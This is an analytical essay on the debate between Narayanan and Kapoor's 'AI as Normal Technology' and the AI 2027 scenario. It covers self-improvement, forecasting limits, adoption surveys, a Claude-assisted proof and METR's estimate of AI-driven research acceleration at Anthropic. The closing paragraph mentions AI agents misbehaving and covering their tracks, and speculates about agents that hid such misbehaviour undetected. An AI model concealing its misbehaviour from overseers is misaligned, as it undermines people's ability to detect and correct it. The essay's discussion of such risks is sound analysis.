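Alexander also thinks self-improvement would weaken the limits that the paper's forecast depends on. "AI as Normal Technology" uses self-driving cars to show that AI learns slowly when mistakes are dangerous. Alexander points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. Self-driving cars may have taken decades because current AI needs so much data, and later systems could need less. He also thinks hospitals and courts are the wrong places to look for evidence of slow adoption, because the actors who matter most in AI 2027 are the AI companies, the government and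 the military. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so they could adopt each new model at once and use it to build the next. Once they had superintelligence, they could use it to remove other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they do not think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because many obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system and better technical design cannot remove them. They mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous costs of not modernising it. This is why the original essay hardly discusses self-improvement, an omission that had surprised Alexander. They concede they could have explained this more clearly.

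The central disagreement is therefore whether a sufficiently capable AI could remove obstacles that people and institutions create. Air traffic control shows that an institution can resist a useful technology for decades, but no earlier technology could draft the reform, argue for it and manage the project. Alexander assumes that a very capable system could do these things, but he doesn't show how it would deal with a legislature or regulator that refused. A system far better than people at persuasion could more easily overcome such a refusal, so the essay's prediction about persuasion matters more than it first appears.

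The two sides also disagree about how fast people were adopting AI in 2025. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He thinks the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and that they often use it without asking their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for purposes that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two figures for doctors differ so much that the surveys probably used different questions or sampled different groups. Neither figure measures how much doctors' decisions depended on the chatbot's answers.

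### The argument about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor complain in the guide that Alexander's response "mostly talks past us", and they decline to answer it point by point. Their best example of him talking past them is their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections.

Alexander accepts that chance puts some limit on forecasting, but sees no reason for that limit to be near human performance. He argues that in every field, someone eventually beats the person everyone thought was the best possible. Forecasting improved after the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified unusually accurate "superforecasters", and again when the website Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's predictions. Alexander suggests that in 1980, Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits. He adds that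 evolution on the African savanna put no particular pressure on humans to become perfect forecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor were baffled by the point about evolution, because the original essay argues at length that biology does not fix human ability and that people become more capable by mastering tools, including AI. On this view, the improvements since 1980 support their argument. They also deny that the limit is fixed, since better polling makes elections easier to predict. They claim that a trained team with fairly simple software can already extract almost everything useful from the available evidence.

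Narayanan and Kapoor are right that Alexander answers a claim about biology that they did not make. But he also asks why the best current teams should be so close to the limit, and in reply they mostly repeat the claim that these teams are close to it. Their reply also makes the prediction harder to test, because if advances in AI improve human teams too, someone has to decide how much AI a team can use and still count as human. Alexander does concede that they chose their example well and that humans might already be near the limit.

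The AI 2027 authors also often ask what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such detailed scenarios make sense only to people who already share the AI 2027 view. They give no number, so Alexander guesses from their comparison with industrialisation and electricity that they expect 50 to 100 years before whatever follows normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's caution is reasonable, but their forecast is difficult to prove wrong without dates.

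### Critics who accept the economics

Other critics, such as Thompson, share Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy but disagree with them about almost everything else. Thompson called the dispute over "normal" "so much more than a war over a word". In their May 2026 newsletter post *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that he agrees AI's effects on the labour market are slow. He points to average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising pay and employment even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. But he thinks AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it can develop dangerous abilities its makers did not foresee, and that this could justify the government in stopping companies from releasing some products.

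Narayanan and Kapoor say many readers divide their argument in the same way, and they consider the division coherent because slow adoption by firms does not slow down criminals. Against Thompson, they argue that such restrictions would have serious drawbacks and would not last. Limits on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and worked partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI does not depend on a similarly scarce material, and they think rival states can match the best models within months. This argument is about which policy would work, so Thompson could accept it and still consider AI abnormally dangerous.

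*AI is not normal technology* contains a more philosophical objection. Its author quotes the sentence about not understating AI's impact, and thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But she thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any previous technology has. She also objects to the step from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies". This is a good objection, because a technology very different from electricity could also arrive gradually. The comparison therefore needs further support, such as evidence that people can control AI and electricity by similar means.

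### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, Kapoor, AI 2027 author Thomas Larsen, and computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought both camps together to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025.

Seven months after publishing their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor signed a joint statement with the AI 2027 team that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, so they clearly do not consider it a fad. The AI 2027 team regards this as a minimum and expects AI to exceed it very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect effects on the scale of earlier general-purpose technologies, and think that AI could in the long run automate most cognitive tasks, as industrialisation did most physical ones.

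The article also defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. Both camps consider AI a normal technology until something close to that exists, and both say the result would not be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. They do not expect this, because they think strong AGI would have to learn from long contact with the real world and could not be fully developed in a laboratory. The three AI 2027 authors who took part, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, gave median dates for its arrival of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively.

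The disagreement can therefore be tested, although perhaps not until 2035. The test also leaves Narayanan and Kapoor some room, because they say their framework could remain helpful if strong AGI arrived more gradually. Nearer-term predictions cannot settle the dispute because both sides share them. Both thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They disagree about what the benchmark scores mean. "AI 2027" treats some of them as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

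### Mathematical breakthroughs

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Dozens of people compiled its 17 million lines, and the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day, according to *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026). Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

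This result is evidence against the view that AI is only hype, but not against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect capabilities to keep increasing. It is also weak evidence about how fast AI will spread, because mathematics, like chess and unlike medicine, lacks most of the obstacles they describe. A computer can check a proof, a failed attempt harms nobody, and mathematicians can use a proof without a regulator's approval or a reorganised workplace.

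The proof does cast some doubt on a prediction both camps made in their joint article, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Alpöge worked with Claude, so the discovery was not independent, and some people would not count mathematics as science. But the result came more than two years before that date, which suggests that both camps may have underestimated progress in areas where a computer can check the answer.

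### Surveys of adoption

Evidence about diffusion has to come from what people do with AI. The guide's figure that under 1% of ChatGPT users used "thinking" models on a given day predates GPT-5 and is now outdated. It also covers just one feature, which people may not have used because they did not know it existed.

Surveys from 2026 show that far more US employees use AI at work occasionally than daily. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, an article for the polling company Gallup, reported that 53% use it at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, cited a study by Gallup and two partner organisations which found that 28% use it at least weekly.

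The benefits are even more concentrated than the use. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* and found that 55% of workers do not use AI for their work even once a month. A third use it at least monthly and say it saves them an hour a week or more. Only 9% say it saves them eight hours or more, but they account for over half of all the hours saved. These are workers' own estimates, and people can misjudge how long a task would otherwise have taken.

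Together, the surveys fit slow diffusion better than they fit a sudden change across the economy. They do not refute Alexander's scenario, which needs rapid adoption mainly in AI companies, governments and armed forces. A poll of American employees could show nothing unusual until quite late in that scenario.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Alexander's argument requires evidence from inside an AI company, and some has been available since November 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's researchers worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data.

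METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The figure was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

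Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio notes that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR says it took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

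Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the guide in September 2025 that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. If the estimate is roughly right, AI was probably causing most of a large speed-up at a leading company a year later, which weakens that claim. METR separately reviewed the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

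The assessment does not show that the loop Alexander expects has begun. It compares two periods, which is not enough to establish whether each improvement makes the next come faster. A speed-up that levelled off at double the old rate would fit the gradual automation that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. METR also measured well-specified tasks, which Narayanan and Kapoor have always said are easier for AI than most real work. Further assessments of the same kind would be more informative, especially if the rate kept rising.

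### How Narayanan and Kapoor have revised their position

Narayanan and Kapoor have given AI self-improvement more weight over time, moving it from a footnote in the guide to the opening argument of the July 2026 keynote. Narayanan told his audience to take it seriously, but said he was not "particularly losing sleep over it" because no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everybody out of work.

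The guide says the thesis would survive self-improvement, while the keynote makes an exception for a discontinuity that self-improvement might cause. The two are compatible if a discontinuity means a break in AI's effects on the world and not just in its capabilities. But such a break may be hard to recognise while it is happening. If research at one company doubled in speed, that would be a significant change but not an obvious discontinuity, so both camps could take the same figures as support for their view.

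Their views on safety changed more. In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had neglected risks during development and trusted companies too much. They also wrote that they had underplayed "jaggedness", AI's tendency to be far better at some tasks than at others, and so had underestimated how quickly it could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. This last admission is substantial because an AI that excels in one dangerous field can do harm there even while it is too unreliable for most offices.

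They maintain that many of their distinctive claims have held up, including what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still bad at covering their tracks and far from causing serious harm, and even the relatively small harms provoked a fierce reaction. Society therefore had a warning and noticed it, as their view predicts. But people catch the agents that hide badly, so the known cases are weaker evidence about any that hid successfully.
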